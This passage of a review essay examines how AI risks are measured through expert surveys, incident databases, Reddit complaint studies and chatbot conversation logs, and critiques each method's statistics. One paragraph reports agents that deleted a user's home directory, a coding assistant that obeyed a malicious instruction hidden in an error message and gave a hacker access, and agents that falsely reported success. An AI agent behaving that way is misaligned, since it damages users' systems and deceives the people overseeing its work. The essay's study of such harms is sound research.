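| Competition that leads to unsafe releases | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

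The first and fifth risks are only 0.05 points apart, so the order of the top five means little. The experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. These estimates are high partly because the definition of catastrophe included a financial loss of $100 billion as well as a million deaths, and such a loss takes far less to bring about.

In a separate question, all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by concentration of power, chosen by 23.5%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the leading concern got only about twice that. Overreliance on AI came eighth on this question but twentieth for severity.

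Job loss was the most common worry in Anthropic's poll of Americans, but unemployment and inequality didn't make the experts' top five for either severity or concern. The two results don't contradict each other, because the poll asked what concerned people personally, while the experts judged harm to the world. The experts still included unemployment and inequality among the five risks they gave more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe after cost-effective precautions.

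On severity, the experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were, especially for risks with no historical record, such as AI that pursues its own goals. They also rated how vulnerable different groups are to each risk. They reached consensus on 81% of the cases with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The definition of consensus may explain part of this difference, because it requires more than 60% of experts to choose the median rating. When the median is the top of the scale, at least half of them must have chosen it.

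Saeri and colleagues don't report how ratings shifted between rounds, so their paper can't show whether the feedback changed anyone's mind. Some experts clearly read the comments, and one complained that others weren't appreciating "the proactive role that users play" in producing toxic content. But the survey filled in people's earlier answers, which saved time and made it easy to leave a rating unchanged. The data are public, so another team could look for changes. Even if the ratings did move closer together, the experts might have learned something or might have just followed the majority.

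The panel's probabilities may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and these experts rated the severity of risks only in fields they had chosen to work in. Research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a good forecasting record do. The panel also judged AI users and others affected by AI to be the most vulnerable groups, but its members were chosen for their expertise, not for their exposure to harm.

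### AI's public figures and the American public

Influence, as well as expertise, can give some people's views more weight. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) studied the 100 people on Time magazine's 2023 list of the most influential figures in AI, who include company founders, academics, artists and political advisers. The researchers took their fears and hopes from the magazine's interviews. They then recruited 330 Americans through Prolific, chosen to match the US population in age, sex, ethnicity and politics.

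The participants wrote down their fears and hopes before reading those of the influencers. Jobs were the most common theme in both groups, with 144 mentions among the 330 participants and 13 among the 100 influencers. After jobs, the participants wrote most about better public services, particularly medicine, while the influencers talked about privacy and the need for regulation. The influencers also described benefits in more detail. One participant hoped AI would do "positive things for mankind", while an influencer might describe a simulation that prepares driverless cars for difficult roads.

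Next, participants saw ten random pairs of statements drawn from the influencers' views. For each pair, they imagined looking back from ten years in the future and chose which one they wished society had spent money on. Their choices produced a ranking of 40 statements, some of which are paraphrased here.

| Rank | Aim |
|---|---|
| 1 | Make sure AI respects human rights |
| 2 | Use AI for scientific breakthroughs |
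| 3 | Keep AI under human oversight |
| 5 | Avoid AI that people can use for violence |
| 6 | Prevent AI from destroying humanity |
| 30 | Remove bias from hiring with AI |
| 34 | Avoid using AI to develop new pathogens |
| 39 | Avoid an AI contest between democratic and authoritarian states |
| 40 | Keep strict regulation from slowing AI down |

New pathogens and competition between states are near the top of the experts' list but near the bottom of the public's. Yet participants ranked preventing violence fifth, and a new pathogen is one means of violence. They ranked human rights first but bias in hiring, which is a human rights problem, thirtieth. They seem to have preferred broad aims to specific ones, so a low rank doesn't show that they would ignore a specific danger if someone explained it.

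The ranking also can't show any priority that the influencers don't share, because every statement on the list came from them. It would have been fairer for the influencers to rank statements from the public as well.

To see which influencers were closest to the public, Moreira and colleagues averaged the public's ranks for the statements each subgroup had made. A score of 0 means the public put those statements at the top, and random statements would average 0.5. Influencers under 38 and academics were closest to the public, and older influencers were furthest away. But some subgroups were very small. The list included 11 billionaires, and if each had contributed one random statement, chance alone would typically have moved their score about 0.09 away from 0.5.

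The paper's comparison of men and women is unusable because it is inconsistent. The results section reports that men are less hopeful than women, but the discussion reports that they are more hopeful. The text also describes subtracting fear from hope, while the printed formula subtracts hope from fear.

The paper also suggests that influencers emphasise regulation to distract from their interest in making money, but the study didn't test their motives. Time's reporters tailored each interview to the person's achievements, so an artist may have talked about copyright because the reporter asked about it. Asking both groups the same question would remove this problem, although few famous people answer surveys.

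### What developers warn about

Developers who publish a model often describe its purpose and limitations in a document called a model card. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 461,181 cards collected in July 2024 from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and most of those sections were unfilled templates. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, contained actual warnings. A language model found 37,401 mentions of risk in them, and removing repetitions left 2,863 distinct risks.

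The team then compared all 37,401 mentions with the 967 risks in the MIT repository at the time and with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database.

| Category | Developers' warnings | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, toxic content and system failures | 81% | About 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
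| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The first row combines two of the study's categories. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 44% of developers' warnings and 27% of incidents, and system failures accounted for 37% and 24%. The researchers' figure in that row is what remains after subtracting their other categories from the total.

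Developers' largest omission is malicious use. Fraud, scams and manipulation alone made up 15% of the incidents. One model card for a video generator warned that it "outputs realistic faces", but not that someone could use those faces to impersonate a victim's relative. Developers can see in testing that a model misreads long texts, but fraud depends on what someone else later does with the model. A separate question about misuse, like the one in Particip-AI, might help developers think of such cases.

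Rao and colleagues say that researchers overlook malicious use too, but the gap is small: its share is 17% among researchers and 22% among incidents. The gaps are larger for misinformation, whose share among researchers is half its share among incidents, and for social and economic harm, whose share among researchers is more than four times its share among incidents.

These percentages don't measure how seriously anyone takes a risk. The repository's figures depend on how finely authors divide a subject, so ten entries on privacy count ten times as much as one entry that covers all of it. Among the developers' risk sections, 96% were exact duplicates, so a warning that thousands of people pasted into their cards counts thousands of times, even if only one person considered the risk.

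The lists also cover different systems. Most models on Hugging Face work with language, while the incidents include a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers. The developer of a program that sorts film reviews has no reason to warn about robots or faked videos. A more direct test would compare each model's card with incidents involving that model.

Companies listed on US stock exchanges also list risks in their filings to investors. *Whose Risks Count?* compares these filings with 1,901 incidents involving the companies' own AI systems. In half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand and did not disclose it in its next filing. The type was missing from the filings for 33% of system failures and 98% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation and concentration of power.

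The study's explanation is that companies must disclose what matters to investors, and harm spread across a whole society seldom leads to a lawsuit or lost sales. This fits the pattern, although the researchers could observe only the filings, not the companies' costs from each harm. Companies have been adding risks to their filings quickly, and the share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For harms to society, however, the share was still 96% after the start of 2024.

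The risks a developer discloses also depend on its audience. Discrimination and toxic content were the most common warnings on model cards in 2024, but company filings before that year left out 85% of the incidents in which such problems harmed whole groups.

### How an event gets into a database

Volunteers send reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and editors check them. The OECD's monitor uses software to collect news stories and a language model to sort them. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had 1,460 incidents and the monitor 9,218. Just 123 named contributors sent in 84% of the database's submissions, so its contents depend heavily on what a small group of people happens to read.

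Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database:

1. Somebody has to be able to notice the harm.
2. Somebody has to recognise that AI was involved.
3. A record of it has to survive.
4. The record has to reach a person who reports it.
5. The database has to pick up the report.
6. The event has to fit the database's definition.

Small differences at each stage compound. If one kind of harm has an 80% chance of passing each of the six filters, about 26% of cases reach the database (0.8⁶). If another has a 50% chance, fewer than 2% do (0.5⁶). If both kinds were equally common, the database would contain about 17 times as many cases of the first as of the second.

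A fatal crash involving a driverless car passes these filters easily. Mengesha and colleagues contrast such events with a credit-scoring system that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Each applicant sees only one refusal, and the lender may replace the system before anyone notices the pattern.

Slow harms to children are just as hard to record. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event to report. Every account in the study came from journalists, lawyers, regulators or companies, and none came from a child. Companies could fill some of these gaps from their own records, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders can't analyse data that developers keep private.

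The number of reported incidents is also a poor measure of how dangerous AI is becoming. The AI Incident Database grew by 68% between January 2025 and spring 2026, from 869 incidents to 1,460. If people use AI twice as much and journalists report a 50% larger share of the harms, the count triples without any single use becoming riskier. Counts can also understate the growth in risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) predicts that journalists will lose interest in individual failures as AI becomes routine, and suggests that underreporting may already outweigh the effect of public attention. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tries to correct for attention by including Google search data in its model, and divides incidents by a measure of use, such as miles driven by autonomous cars.

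Incident records also vary in what one entry represents. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 entries for 2025 about conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They estimated that these entries represented between about 10,000 and 110,000 cases, because a few described problems across many users while others concerned one person. The OECD's monitor can instead split one event into several, since its software may treat articles published more than four days apart as separate incidents.

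Both databases cover only actual or potential harm, so researchers cannot use them to check whether the benefits people expect have arrived. A patient whose illness AI caught early, for example, would not appear in either. Researchers need other evidence for that, such as clinical trials or measurements of time saved at work.

### When a list and the record disagree

Incident databases are more useful for finding omitted risks than for refuting worries. Developers' failure to mention fraud is a gap, because the databases contain many cases of it. A worry with few recorded incidents is harder to judge, because the worry may be mistaken, the harm may be going unrecorded, or it may not have happened yet.

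Job loss could be any of these. Many Americans worry about it, but the whole category of social, economic and environmental harm makes up only 4% of the incidents that Rao and colleagues examined. Layoffs are unlikely to be recorded as AI incidents, since an employer can give another reason for them, and a company that stops hiring produces no event to record. Employment statistics could show whether people are losing work in occupations that use AI heavily. If they showed no such losses after years of widespread use, the fear would begin to look mistaken.

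Rao and colleagues regard researchers' emphasis on such harms as forward-looking, because effects on a whole society take time to appear. That is reasonable, but the same defence applies to any forecast that hasn't come true. A forecast like this can be tested only if the forecaster says when the harm should appear and where.

The Delphi experts set a date, but their forecasts of catastrophe will be hard to score one at a time. They gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If a sceptic put the chance at 1%, five years without one would have a probability of 78.5% on the experts' estimate and 99% on the sceptic's, so that outcome would favour the sceptic only slightly. The 18 risks rated at 10% or more would provide a stronger test together. If the ratings were right and the risks were independent, there would be at least an 85% chance of one or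 more catastrophes by 2030. But the risks are probably linked, and the experts never estimated the chance that at least one would occur. Adding that question to a future round would make the panel's forecast much easier to check.

Agreement between a list and the incident record can also mislead. People who read a news story about a voice-cloning scam may mention the scam in a survey, and a volunteer may submit the same story to an incident database. The two sources would then agree because both depend on that story. For independent confirmation, researchers need accounts that don't come from news coverage.

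## What public posts about AI reveal

People post on public forums about harm AI has done to them, without a journalist or researcher having to ask. These posts therefore depend less on news coverage than incident databases do, although the news may still influence what people post. Researchers cannot read millions of posts themselves, so they now use language models for most of the reading, and the results depend on what the models keep, discard and merge.

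### From 5.7 million posts to 47 kinds of harm

To choose forums, Rowe and colleagues first had a language model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, look for accounts of AI harm in a sample of posts from all active Reddit communities in May and June 2026. They kept the 1,000 communities with the highest share of such posts and gathered their posts since January 2025, leaving out comments and posts of fewer than 50 words. The same model did every later step.

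| Step | What the model did | What people checked |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Sorted 5.7 million posts and kept 575,000 as being about AI harm | 100 posts, of which it had sorted 84% correctly |
| Code | Noted who was harmed, who was using the AI, why the author was writing, how serious the harm seemed, and which data and AI capabilities were involved | 94 posts, with 86% of codes correct |
| Summarise | Described the harm in two or three sentences | 100 summaries: 93% described a harm that was in the post, and 96% included the main one |
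| Build categories | Listed the concepts in the summaries, merged 1.6 million of them into 43,000, and arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories | The finished list, against the MIT AI Risk Repository |
| Label | Gave each post every category that clearly fitted | 129 labels on 60 posts, with 89% correct |

Besides checking the model's output, the researchers labelled 434 posts by hand while developing the filter's instructions, and they revised the codes three times after reading how the model had applied them. Running the model cost $3,515 in total, so a company or a regulator could afford to repeat the exercise every month.

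Two researchers checked whether the labels the model gave a post were correct, but not whether it had missed any. A category's total could therefore be much too low even though 89% of the labels are correct. The researchers agreed with each other in only 72% of cases, because many posts are vague enough to be read in several ways.

Nobody could check the categories in the same way, because there is no correct list to compare them with. Eleven of the twelve categories have exactly four subcategories and the other has three, although the instructions asked for between two and eight. AI harms are unlikely to divide so evenly, so some of the boundaries probably reflect the model's tendencies more than the posts. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how human researchers would have divided the same material.

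The merging step also makes it harder to find new harms early. The model received only the 20,000 concepts that appeared in the most posts, so the other 23,000 had no influence on the categories. Harms that only a few people have encountered are the most likely to be lost here. Posts about them might still be among the 21,629 under "Other", which would be a good place to start looking for new harms.

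### What the filter let in and what it missed

The filter's published precision is 0.70 and its recall is 0.97, but that recall figure is too high for the whole collection, as explained earlier. The table applies the error rates from the check to all 5.7 million posts and also shows how many irrelevant posts the filter let through. The team does not report these results, which are calculated from its published figures.

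| | Accepted posts | Rejected posts |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the check | 50 | 50 |
| About AI harm in the check | 35 | 1 |
| Number in the whole collection | 574,760 | 5,179,745 |
| About AI harm, at the same rate | 402,000 | 104,000 |
| Not about AI harm, at the same rate | 172,000 | 5,076,000 |

On these figures, about 170,000 of the 575,000 accepted posts are false positives, and recall is about 0.80.

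That recall figure depends on the single relevant post found among the 50 rejected posts checked. The estimate would have been 1.00 if the researchers had found none and 0.66 if they had found two. Checking 1,000 rejected posts would make the estimate much more reliable. If 20 of those were relevant, recall would probably be between 0.72 and 0.86. The precision figure is more reliable, but it is based on only 50 posts, so the number of false positives could be between about 110,000 and 250,000.

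Rowe and colleagues expected the labelling step to remove irrelevant posts, but it doesn't seem to have done so. If 30% of the accepted posts were irrelevant, about 18 of the 60 posts in the label check should have been, yet all 60 had at least one correct label. One possible explanation is that the sample wasn't fully random, because the researchers had picked posts to cover every label. A likelier one is that the user frustration category is broad enough to cover almost any complaint about an AI product. Someone checking the filter might not count a post about the price of a subscription as AI harm, but the post would still fit the subcategory for paywalls. The 575,000 posts are probably best understood as complaints about AI, many of them minor.

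### What people complained about

User frustration appears in 45% of the posts, followed by wrong or invented answers (16%), and psychological distress and technical failures (14% each). Privacy ranks sixth at 13%. A post can count in several categories.

Two researchers compared the categories in the Reddit list with the 24 types of risk in the MIT repository and judged that the list fully covered 13, partly covered 8, and missed 3: concentration of power, environmental harm, and the welfare of AI systems themselves. The list does worse on the five risks that the experts on Saeri and colleagues' panel rated most severe on average. It fully covers only false or misleading information, misses concentration of power, and partly covers the other three, sometimes only on a generous reading. For example, the closest match for competition between developers is a subcategory about exaggerated marketing.

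The posts are more useful for detail about everyday harms. On privacy, the model separated four complaints:

- Exposure of personal information (36,045 posts). One person had used a chatbot as a therapist, then deleted the account, and was still terrified that the conversations would leak.
- Surveillance (21,638). A new employee resigned after learning that an AI system was recording calls and watching the front desk.
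- Use of people's data for training without consent (8,091). Some users found that their privacy settings changed back after each update.
- Leaks of business data (6,896). An employee saw a junior colleague paste more than 200 customer records into a chatbot.

Each complaint calls for a different remedy. A survey of victims would miss the last one, because the customers may never learn that anyone pasted their records anywhere.

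Gig work was the most common subject of posts about unfairness, with 34,023 posts compared with 5,380 about automated hiring. Delivery drivers and people who label data for AI companies complained about pay and ratings that they couldn't predict or contest. One driver accepted an order at 2:45 and was told to collect it by 2:43, and the app then lowered the driver's punctuality score. The count depends on a broad definition of AI that includes any automated decision-making, and on the choice of forums, since the team selected communities where such complaints were frequent.

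Complaints about exaggerated claims for AI took up a steadily growing share of the collection. The researchers read samples of these posts and found many about managers who didn't know what AI could do but had ordered staff to use it. The staff then had to make it work without support and correct its output. The team didn't count how many of the 12,017 posts in this subcategory were about workplaces.

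Only about 4% of the Reddit complaints (24,336 posts) were about losing work to AI. Another 7% expressed anxiety about AI's effects, including on people's careers. In YouGov's poll, 64% of Americans were worried about job loss, and about 25% of North American Claude users raised jobs or the economy in interviews. The Reddit figures are shares of complaints, not people, and a worried person may never post about it. But ranking public concerns by number of posts would put job loss below software bugs, which had 37,746.

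### Agents, grief and early warning

Posts about AI agents rose steeply in early 2026, both in number and as a share of the collection. Agents are systems that act on a user's behalf, for example by changing files or making purchases. The rise coincided with the spread of OpenClaw, an agent program, and of a feature that lets Anthropic's Claude operate a computer. One user came back to find that an agent had deleted their home directory. In another case, a coding assistant followed a malicious instruction hidden in an installation error message and gave a hacker access to the computer. Other users complained that an agent had reported success when it had done nothing. Rowe and colleagues conclude that people worry about what agents are able to do, and also about whether they can tell what an agent has done and stop it in time.

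The way the team chose its forums could exaggerate any upward trend. Suppose posts about harm make up an average of 10% of posts in every community, but the share varies between 5% and 15% from month to month. If researchers pick the communities that were at 15% in June 2026 and look back, they will see a rise from about 10% to 15%, even though nothing has changed overall. Forums about new products are also more likely to qualify than forums about products that people had stopped discussing by then. The increase in posts about agents has an obvious cause and is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Repeating the study with communities chosen from January 2025 posts would show how much of the growth remains.

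This problem can't explain the spikes in grief over chatbot companions, because those came earlier and faded. The largest were in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o model with GPT-5, and in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. Smaller ones came after Character.AI, a companion service, restricted users under 18 in October 2025 and phased out older models the next spring. Some users wrote as if someone had died, while others said they hadn't lost a friend and only wanted to choose the tone they preferred. There were 8,477 such posts, about 1.5% of the collection, and more than half came from three communities.

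The reaction was visible in the posts within days. However, the researchers ran their model in August 2026, a year after the first big spike, and it built the grief category from all 18 months of posts. Nobody has shown that the system would have raised an alarm at the time. Researchers could test this by building the categories from posts up to July 2025, labelling later posts week by week, and counting both useful and false alarms.

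Grief over GPT-4o was also easy to detect. OpenAI knew when it was withdrawing the model and brought it back for a while after users protested, so it evidently noticed the reaction without such a monitoring system. Monitoring would be more useful for a harm that develops without any announcement, such as a gradual change in how a chatbot responds to people in distress.

A small, unrepresentative collection of accounts can be enough for early warning. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) examines 185 accounts of mental health harm volunteered by people who believed a chatbot was involved. The researchers analysed the accounts urgently because the outcomes could be severe and nobody was collecting data on them. They call the results preliminary safety signals and don't claim to show how common such harm is or whether chatbots caused it.

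### Complaints about seven chatbots

Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, compared complaints about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral and Qwen in 4,438 highly ranked Reddit posts and 48,797 comments written between November 2022 and June 2025. They used GPT-4.1-mini to assign each complaint to one of the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI defined by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The model's choices matched human labels in 87% of a test sample of 200.

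| Characteristic at issue | Share of complaints |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | 58.4% |
| Accountable and transparent | 16.4% |
| Secure and resilient | 9.3% |
| Safe | 6.4% |
| Fair | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 3.9% |
| Explainable | 1.2% |

Users complained mostly about problems they could see for themselves, such as wrong facts and misunderstood requests. Other complaints varied by product. Safety and fairness came up more than expected for ChatGPT, privacy for Gemini, and security and resilience for Claude. The complaints about security and resilience were mostly that the service was unstable or unavailable, rather than hacked.

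These profiles, which Li, Ma and colleagues call risk fingerprints, show what each product's critics talk about, not how risky the product is. Because the shares add up to 100%, an improvement in one area makes the others look worse. Suppose a chatbot attracts 60 complaints about reliability, 4 about privacy and 36 about other things. If its developer halves the reliability complaints, privacy rises from 4% to almost 6% of the total, although users' data is no less safe. A fair comparison would need the number of complaints per user, and would also have to account for different chatbots attracting different kinds of users.

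Privacy makes up 3.9% of complaints in this study but appears in 13% of Rowe and colleagues' posts. Both teams used Reddit, but Rowe and colleagues included posts about smart cameras, workplace monitoring and other systems besides chatbots, covered a later period, and let a single post count in several categories. The two figures therefore don't show that concern about privacy has tripled.

### Benefits, and how the choice of forum affects them

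A collection of complaints can't show the benefits of AI. In *Frictionless Love*, a study of AI companions, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for both benefits and harms. They searched 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities and found 8,207 descriptions of an exchange between a person and a companion, from which they extracted 11,245 benefits and 10,852 harms.

The near balance is weak evidence of whether companions do more good than harm, because a small benefit and a ruined marriage each count once. Comparing the roles that companions play is more informative. Agarwal and colleagues found that people valued companions acting as coaches because they gave practical help and supported personal growth. Yet 25% of the coaches were associated with disruption to the user's life, such as damaged relationships or neglected goals. Companions acting as romantic partners were linked more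 often to attachment and to managing moods. The finding about coaches is useful to developers who assume that only romantic chatbots carry a risk of dependency. However, the researchers inferred the signs of addiction from what people wrote and made no clinical diagnosis.

*My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,506 posts from a single community, r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, where people discuss their relationships with chatbots. In many posts, people said their lives had improved overall, and few posts described harm. The most commonly reported benefits were less loneliness, support at any hour and better mental health. Many of the relationships had begun by accident, while the person was using a chatbot for something else.

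A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the posts. When the researchers repeated the task with a different model, the two often disagreed. For questions with several possible answers, the average overlap was 0.51, calculated as the number of labels both models chose divided by the number that at least one chose. For example, if one model labels a post "relief from loneliness" and "relief from anxiety", and the other labels it "relief from loneliness" and "better sleep", they share one label out of three and score 0.33. Given this much disagreement, the broad finding that benefits outnumber harms may hold with a different model, but the exact share for each benefit might not.

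Posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI may underrepresent bad experiences with chatbots. The forum describes itself as a restricted community, aims to be supportive, and bans discussion of whether AI is conscious. A person whose relationship with a chatbot has gone badly has little reason to write there and may look for help elsewhere. The researchers could also get only the top-ranked posts, which are the ones other members liked.

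In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) analysed posts from r/ChatbotAddiction and from r/AIDangers, where people discuss broader threats. The largest group of posts, at 39%, was about difficulty controlling one's use of AI. One person had exchanged almost 13,000 messages with the same chatbot, and another had failed a course after handing in AI-generated work with invented content.

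That 39% is largely a result of choosing a forum about addiction. If Zhu and colleagues had taken more posts from r/AIDangers, the figure would have been lower. Almost half of the posts in that 39% were about quitting, coping or supporting one another. The paper also reports 2,428 posts, but the numbers in its table of themes add up to only 1,185. It doesn't explain the difference or describe any human check of the model's labels.

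The two forums show that some people flourish with a chatbot companion and others can't stop using one, but not how many people are in each group. *LLM Use for Mental Health (2025)* compares how people with conditions such as depression, anxiety and ADHD feel about chatbots. It draws on several social media platforms, so its results depend less on one community's rules, but it still leaves out everyone who doesn't post.

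Conversations with AI give a different picture of dependency from public posts about it. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 114 conversations donated for research by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They found at least one behaviour related to emotional overreliance in 63% of the conversations and visible harm in 10.5%. Their list of behaviours is broad, and they don't consider the most common one, treating the AI as a genuine companion, harmful in itself.

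Compulsive return to the chatbot, a central complaint on r/ChatbotAddiction, appeared only once in these conversations. This may be partly because people who use chatbots compulsively are less likely to donate their records. A transcript also shows only that someone came back, while in a post the same person can explain that they had deleted the app twice and reinstalled it at three in the morning. Someone who compared the two sources without considering this could easily conclude that the posters were exaggerating.

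### Whether posts are more authentic than answers

Li, Ma and colleagues write that Reddit captures "more authentic user experiences than those elicited in surveys or interviews". Pataranutaporn and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues similarly argue that people are more candid when they write under a pseudonym. None of the three studies tests this by comparing posts with the same people's survey or interview answers.

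The argument has some merit. People who post publicly are not limited to a researcher's list of options, and a pseudonym makes it easier to admit something embarrassing. The person who feared that their therapy conversations would leak had told the chatbot about intrusive thoughts, which few people would mention to an interviewer from an AI company. Anthropic's interviewer even asked participants to leave out private details.

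People on a forum write for an audience whose preferences they know, and moderators remove posts that break the rules. Researchers who take only highly ranked posts, as Li, Ma and colleagues did, add another filter, because readers vote for posts that are funny, shocking or agreeable. Agarwal and colleagues likewise used only r/CharacterAI posts whose upvotes exceeded their downvotes by a set margin. An ordinary account of a mildly useful chatbot is therefore unlikely to be included in such studies.

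People are also more likely to post after a bad experience than after an unremarkable week. Suppose that out of 10,000 users, 100 suffer a severe harm and 2,000 a mild one. If 10% of the first group and 0.5% of the second write a post about it, each group produces 10 posts. Half of the posts would then describe the severe harm, even though the mild one is 20 times as common. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit may overrepresent extreme experiences and miss people who quietly stop using AI. One person can also write many posts, and none of these studies estimates how many people wrote the posts it counts.

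Rowe and colleagues point out that Reddit's users differ from the general public in age, sex, nationality and education. Survey researchers can partly correct for such differences by asking respondents about themselves and weighting the answers. Researchers who study pseudonymous posts usually can't do this because they don't know the age, sex, nationality or education of the people posting.

Some posts may not describe anyone's experience. Rowe and colleagues mention that social media contain more and more AI-generated text, but their method has no step for detecting it. Not all of it would be misleading, since a person may use a chatbot to tidy up a true story. Advertising is a greater problem. In one post they quote under leaked personal information, the writer praises a shopping tool for covering more products than its rivals, then expresses doubt about entering card details and asks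 whether others have had a good experience. The writer may be sincere, but a marketing agency could have written the same post. Surveys have a similar problem, since some paid respondents use AI to write their answers.

People post about AI without being asked by a researcher, so their posts can cover topics that a questionnaire would leave out. This does not show that posts are more truthful. To find out whether they are, researchers could recruit people who had posted about a harm, ask them about it privately, and see which details they changed or withdrew. They could also put the same questions to people who had suffered a similar harm and never posted, which would show what is missing from the public record because most people don't post.

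### Harms to society, and the case for scouting

Posts reveal less about harms spread across a whole society. In more than 70% of the posts Rowe and colleagues studied, the writer was the person harmed. People know when a chatbot has given them bad tax advice, but they can hardly trace a higher electricity bill or a weaker democracy to a particular AI system.

The method adds to this weakness because its filter accepted discussion of hypothetical harms only if the author clearly expressed anxiety, dread or distress. Someone who calmly argued that a few companies were gaining too much power would probably not have passed. The researchers looked for posts about the three missing MIT risks and found some, but too few for the model to give them a category. On r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction, which Zhu and colleagues chose because of their subject matter, about a fifth of the classified posts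 were about loss of control over AI or about economic and social disruption. Reddit users do write about such risks, so the absence of these risks from a list of categories is weak evidence that users don't care about them.

Rowe and colleagues anticipate many of these objections. They call the posts "partial, distributed and noisy traces" of harm and describe their system as a scouting tool. In their view, there are more potential harms than any research group can study in depth, so a quick and cheap search should show where to look. Interviews, workshops and audits by affected communities would then follow, to understand the harm. They also admit that they chose which trends to describe with an eye to problems designers can fix, and say that labour economists or environmental scientists might have chosen others. All five authors did the research at Google, and most of the examples they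 print leave out product names, so readers can't tell how many of those complaints concern Google's products.

The reply is convincing when the purpose is to discover problems. Even if 30% of the posts are irrelevant, a product team that reads 20 accounts of agents deleting files has learned something it can act on. The reply is less convincing for the trends and rankings, because a change in who posts, or in how well the filter works on new topics, can look like a change in how many people are harmed. Rowe and colleagues leave the question of whether the anxieties in the posts predict later harms to future research.

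Public posts about AI are only useful if someone follows them up. For example, if gig workers post complaints about impossible pickup times, researchers could ask a random sample of delivery drivers how often this had happened to them in the past month.

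## What records of AI conversations reveal

Chatbot companies have records of routine use that people rarely post about. These logs also contain medical questions, business plans and confessions that users did not write for researchers to read. Some companies therefore have language models read the conversations, so that their analysts see only the totals.

### Counting conversations that nobody reads

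The best-documented tool for this is Anthropic's Clio, which the company renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clio*, it works in five steps:

1. A language model answers the researchers' questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
2. A second model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an algorithm groups the answers whose numbers are similar.
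3. The tool drops groups with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A language model writes a title and a short summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. A model reads the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

Suppose a woman asks whether her new blood pressure tablets could be causing her cough, and mentions her employer and her town. The first model might write only "explain a possible side effect of a medicine". If thousands of other people ask similar questions, the tool groups her conversation with theirs and adds one to the total. If she were instead one of a handful of people asking about a rare drug, the tool would drop the group or merge it with others.

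Dropping small groups protects people with unusual problems, but it makes the published results less useful for early warning, since a new harm begins with only a few cases. Outside researchers can't trace a suspicious group to the individual accounts in it, but Anthropic's safety staff can, according to the company's post about the tool, *Clio* (2024).

Tamkin and colleagues tested the tool on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. The privacy protections performed well in the company's tests, but they have no formal guarantee, which would set a mathematical limit on what anyone could learn about one person from the results. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from published results and failed. In *CLIOPATRA*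 (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz nevertheless dispute that layers of safeguards are enough without a formal guarantee.

Anthropic recently used the tool to study 250,000 conversations from a single week before the US midterm elections. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. Only about 0.01% asked Claude whom or what to vote for, and about 0.002% broke the company's election rules. That 0.002% is at most five conversations, and another week's sample could easily have contained two or eight. The study is evidence that such requests are rare, but it can't show whether they are becoming more common.

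### What people use chatbots for

The newest edition of the Anthropic Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, covers a period that includes April and May 2026. It sampled conversations continuously, whereas earlier editions each sampled conversations from a single week. A model sorted each conversation by its main output, such as a report or a recipe, and by whether it was for work, coursework or personal use.

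In the largest study of ChatGPT so far, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) used a model to classify about 1.1 million messages that people on consumer plans sent between May 2024 and June 2025.

| | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | Conversations | Messages |
| Most common categories | Explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%), guidance (11%) | Practical guidance (29%), seeking information (24%), writing (24%) |
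| Personal or non-work use | About 35% on weekdays, just under 50% at weekends | 73% in June 2025 |
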